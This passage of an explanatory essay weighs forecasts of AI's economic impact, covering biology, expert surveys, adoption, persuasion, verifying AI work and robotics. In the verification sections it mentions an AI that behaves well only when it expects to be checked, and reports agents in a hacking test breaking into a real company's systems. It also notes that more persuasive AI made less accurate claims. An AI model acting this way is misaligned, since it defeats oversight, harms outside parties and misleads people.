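He expects these to hold AI back heavily at first. He argues that AI will find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace slower animal experiments.

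Amodei is most optimistic about biology because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made years earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Scientists turned it into a tool for editing genes about 25 years after first noticing it.

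This evidence is weaker than it appears. For about 20 of those years nobody had shown that CRISPR was a defence, and showing this took experiments as well as insight. The same people may also keep making discoveries partly because their first success brought them money and staff.

His argument about clinical trials is stronger. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. Better thinking could therefore shorten trials by producing more effective drugs, without anyone relaxing the rules. He still doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

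He is less confident about economic growth, where human constraints matter more. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, but he says it won't happen by default. He has noticed that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, while the technologies people block, such as nuclear power, tend to require collective decisions. If he is right, AI will lose more of its value where people have to agree than where one person can act alone. The rapid spread of hybrid corn among Iowa's farmers supports his view.

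Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, but some readers think he expects too little. One of them, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

### What surveys ask, and how forecasters have done

Most expert surveys ask when AI will be able to do something and leave out whether people will let it. In 2023 Katja Grace and co-authors asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date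 was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that neither is reliable.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes economists and AI researchers about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) by 2047. This question also concerns what AI can do, not how much people will use it.

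Grace and her colleagues asked about the effects more directly in an earlier survey, in 2016. They asked how likely the pace of technological progress was to increase dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty. The AI researchers therefore thought a delay much more likely than a permanent cap.

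Individual forecasts of growth are further apart. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives two people's forecasts of when economic growth will exceed 5 per cent a year. One expected it between 2035 and 2040, the other between 2055 and 2060. They disagreed largely about how soon AI would learn common sense and physical tasks. Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects its effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

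Experts have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Predictions about the use of AI, however, have tended to be overestimates. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still need them.

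Narayanan and Kapoor point to the same contrast in the 2021 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He predicted the technology of the following years with remarkable accuracy but got its social effects largely wrong. According to the blog Future Economist, Charles Jones said in a lecture that technologists had been right about AI's development but might overlook obstacles to its use. Cowen's rule is to trust AI experts about AI, and people who study the spread of technology about how fast AI will spread.

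The rule is sensible, but it is based on a few memorable cases, and nobody has studied the spread of a technology that can help with its own adoption. Expert judgement is fairly good evidence that AI will gain abilities sooner than sceptics expect, but that those abilities will take longer to have effects than developers expect. It is weak evidence about particular dates or growth rates, because the experts disagree about them and mostly describe their own estimates as guesses.

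### Helping people carry out advice

An AI adviser could help carry out the changes it recommends. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian weaving mills, where companies adopted far more of the advice when the consultants stayed to help. AI developers have begun to offer such help. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

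Those engineers are people, so few customers can have one, but an AI could do much of their work for everyone else. The main obstacle is that people have to want the help, and many of the Indian companies turned it down even when it was free.

### Persuading people

If people reject good advice because it fails to convince them, a more persuasive AI could help. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and co-authors found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The new result casts doubt on that prediction but doesn't refute it, since people who give to a cause they care about may not be acting against their interests.

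A donation also takes only one decision, whereas a patient with a bad back has to decide every day to exercise. The cutters in Sialkot needed better pay more than they needed persuading.

The more serious objection is that persuasion works just as well for bad advice. In a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and co-authors found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Much of the AI's advice at the clinics in Kano was poor, so health workers who accepted every suggestion would probably have treated their patients no better.

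### Letting AI act

If an AI acts instead of advising, nobody has to judge or carry out each suggestion. For example, the people who had an AI help them spot fake hotel reviews would have done better to let it decide. But somebody still has to check whether the AI is doing the job properly.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking becomes the last weak link. The cost of doing work falls with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. A lawyer who needs an hour to check a contract can check about 2,000 a year, whether each one costs a dollar or a cent to write with AI. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the amount people can verify strictly caps the value they get from AI. They think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators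 and tools that write short pieces of code, whose results a user can check in seconds.

They sort work into four kinds.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI can do it safely | AI does it, and hidden errors build up |
| **Hard to automate** | People do it, and others can judge the result | People do it, and the result is hard to judge |

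They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that skips the checks saves money immediately, while other people bear much of the cost if something goes wrong. People who can check the work may also become scarcer. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. Existing experts also have an incentive to turn what they know into training data for the AI that replaces them.

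### Whether AI can check AI

Another AI could do the checking. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and on code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human experts 63 per cent of the time. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers create false confidence because they share the blind spots of the systems they check. There is some evidence for this. In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-authors found that when two AI models both got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

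An AI checker is less useful when it shares blind spots with the system it checks, but it still helps. If 50 out of 1,000 contracts are faulty, a checker that catches 90 per cent of faults leaves 5. If half of the faults are invisible to both systems and the checker catches 90 per cent of the rest, 27 or 28 remain. That is still a large improvement, but it is dangerous if the law firm thinks only 5 remain.

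Human checkers can estimate how often an AI makes serious mistakes by reading a random sample of its work. A lawyer who reads 300 contracts chosen at random and finds no serious faults can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole batch have one. The same sample size works for 10,000 contracts or 10 million, so human checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount of work. For ordinary mistakes, the strict cap that Catalini and colleagues describe therefore seems too strong. But a lawyer who reads only 300 contracts will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000, even if that fault could bankrupt a client. Sampling could also fail to detect an AI that behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

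Human review causes delays, but it is also a safeguard. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, the month before.

### Replacing slow organisations

A better-run competitor can take a slow company's customers without convincing its managers of anything. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. New firms built around AI, or run by it, could do the same in other industries.

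Cowen objects that much of the economy doesn't work like retailing. Nobody can open a rival court or drug regulator, and a badly run hospital may stay open because its town has no other. Competition can also be weak where it is allowed, as it was among the Indian textile companies.

But slow sectors alone can't keep growth as low as Cowen expects. If half of the economy stood still and the other, competitive half doubled its output in ten years, total output would rise by about 25 per cent, or more than 2 per cent a year, even with the strong bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti assume. By the same calculation, a gain of only half a percentage point a year would mean that the competitive half became only about 11 per cent more productive in ten years. So Cowen's forecast requires AI to have modest effects even in businesses that are free to adopt it, which is a much stronger claim than that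 universities and governments will be slow.

### Robots for physical work

Robots could remove the need for people to do physical tasks. Driverless cars are the best evidence so far. In 2004 the most successful car in a race organised by the American government covered just over 7 miles of a desert course before it got stuck. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Narayanan uses the same technology as an example of slow progress, because the cars took decades to learn one skill and had to learn it largely by driving on real roads.

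Manufacturing robots takes time as well, but this limit may be less severe. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. If manufacturers produced that many general-purpose robots in one year and then doubled production annually, they would have made well over 100 million by the end of the eighth year. It is more uncertain whether such robots could do most manual jobs.

Until machines can do the physical work themselves, an AI could direct people to do it. Amodei imagines AI telling people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. This would work best with people who already have the manual skills. In the laboratory study, beginners with an AI adviser did no better than those without one.

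### Which decisions people should keep

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers can test whether a hospital needs a radiologist to read each X-ray by comparing patients' health with and without one. But a defendant may want a human judge even after learning that an AI makes fewer mistakes, and no experiment can show that the defendant is wrong.

Several of the forecasters make claims about what should happen as well as what will. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI lie outside the technology and should stay there, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. Amodei thinks governments shouldn't hand economic policy to an AI even if it could manage the economy, and he wants AI to assist judges without replacing them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat human institutions as impurities for AI to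 remove.

People's reasons for rejecting an AI's advice affect how we count the losses. If residents reject an AI's plan for a faster road because it would destroy a park they love, the town loses less than the value of the time drivers would have saved. If they reject it because nobody explained it properly, the loss is real. A forecaster who treats every refusal as a bottleneck will therefore exaggerate the gain from taking people out of the decision.

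Cowen expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes how people live. He thinks many opponents will accept that AI has benefits but will have raised their children for a different world and won't want this one. He predicts a "massive fight" and says he has no idea how it will end.
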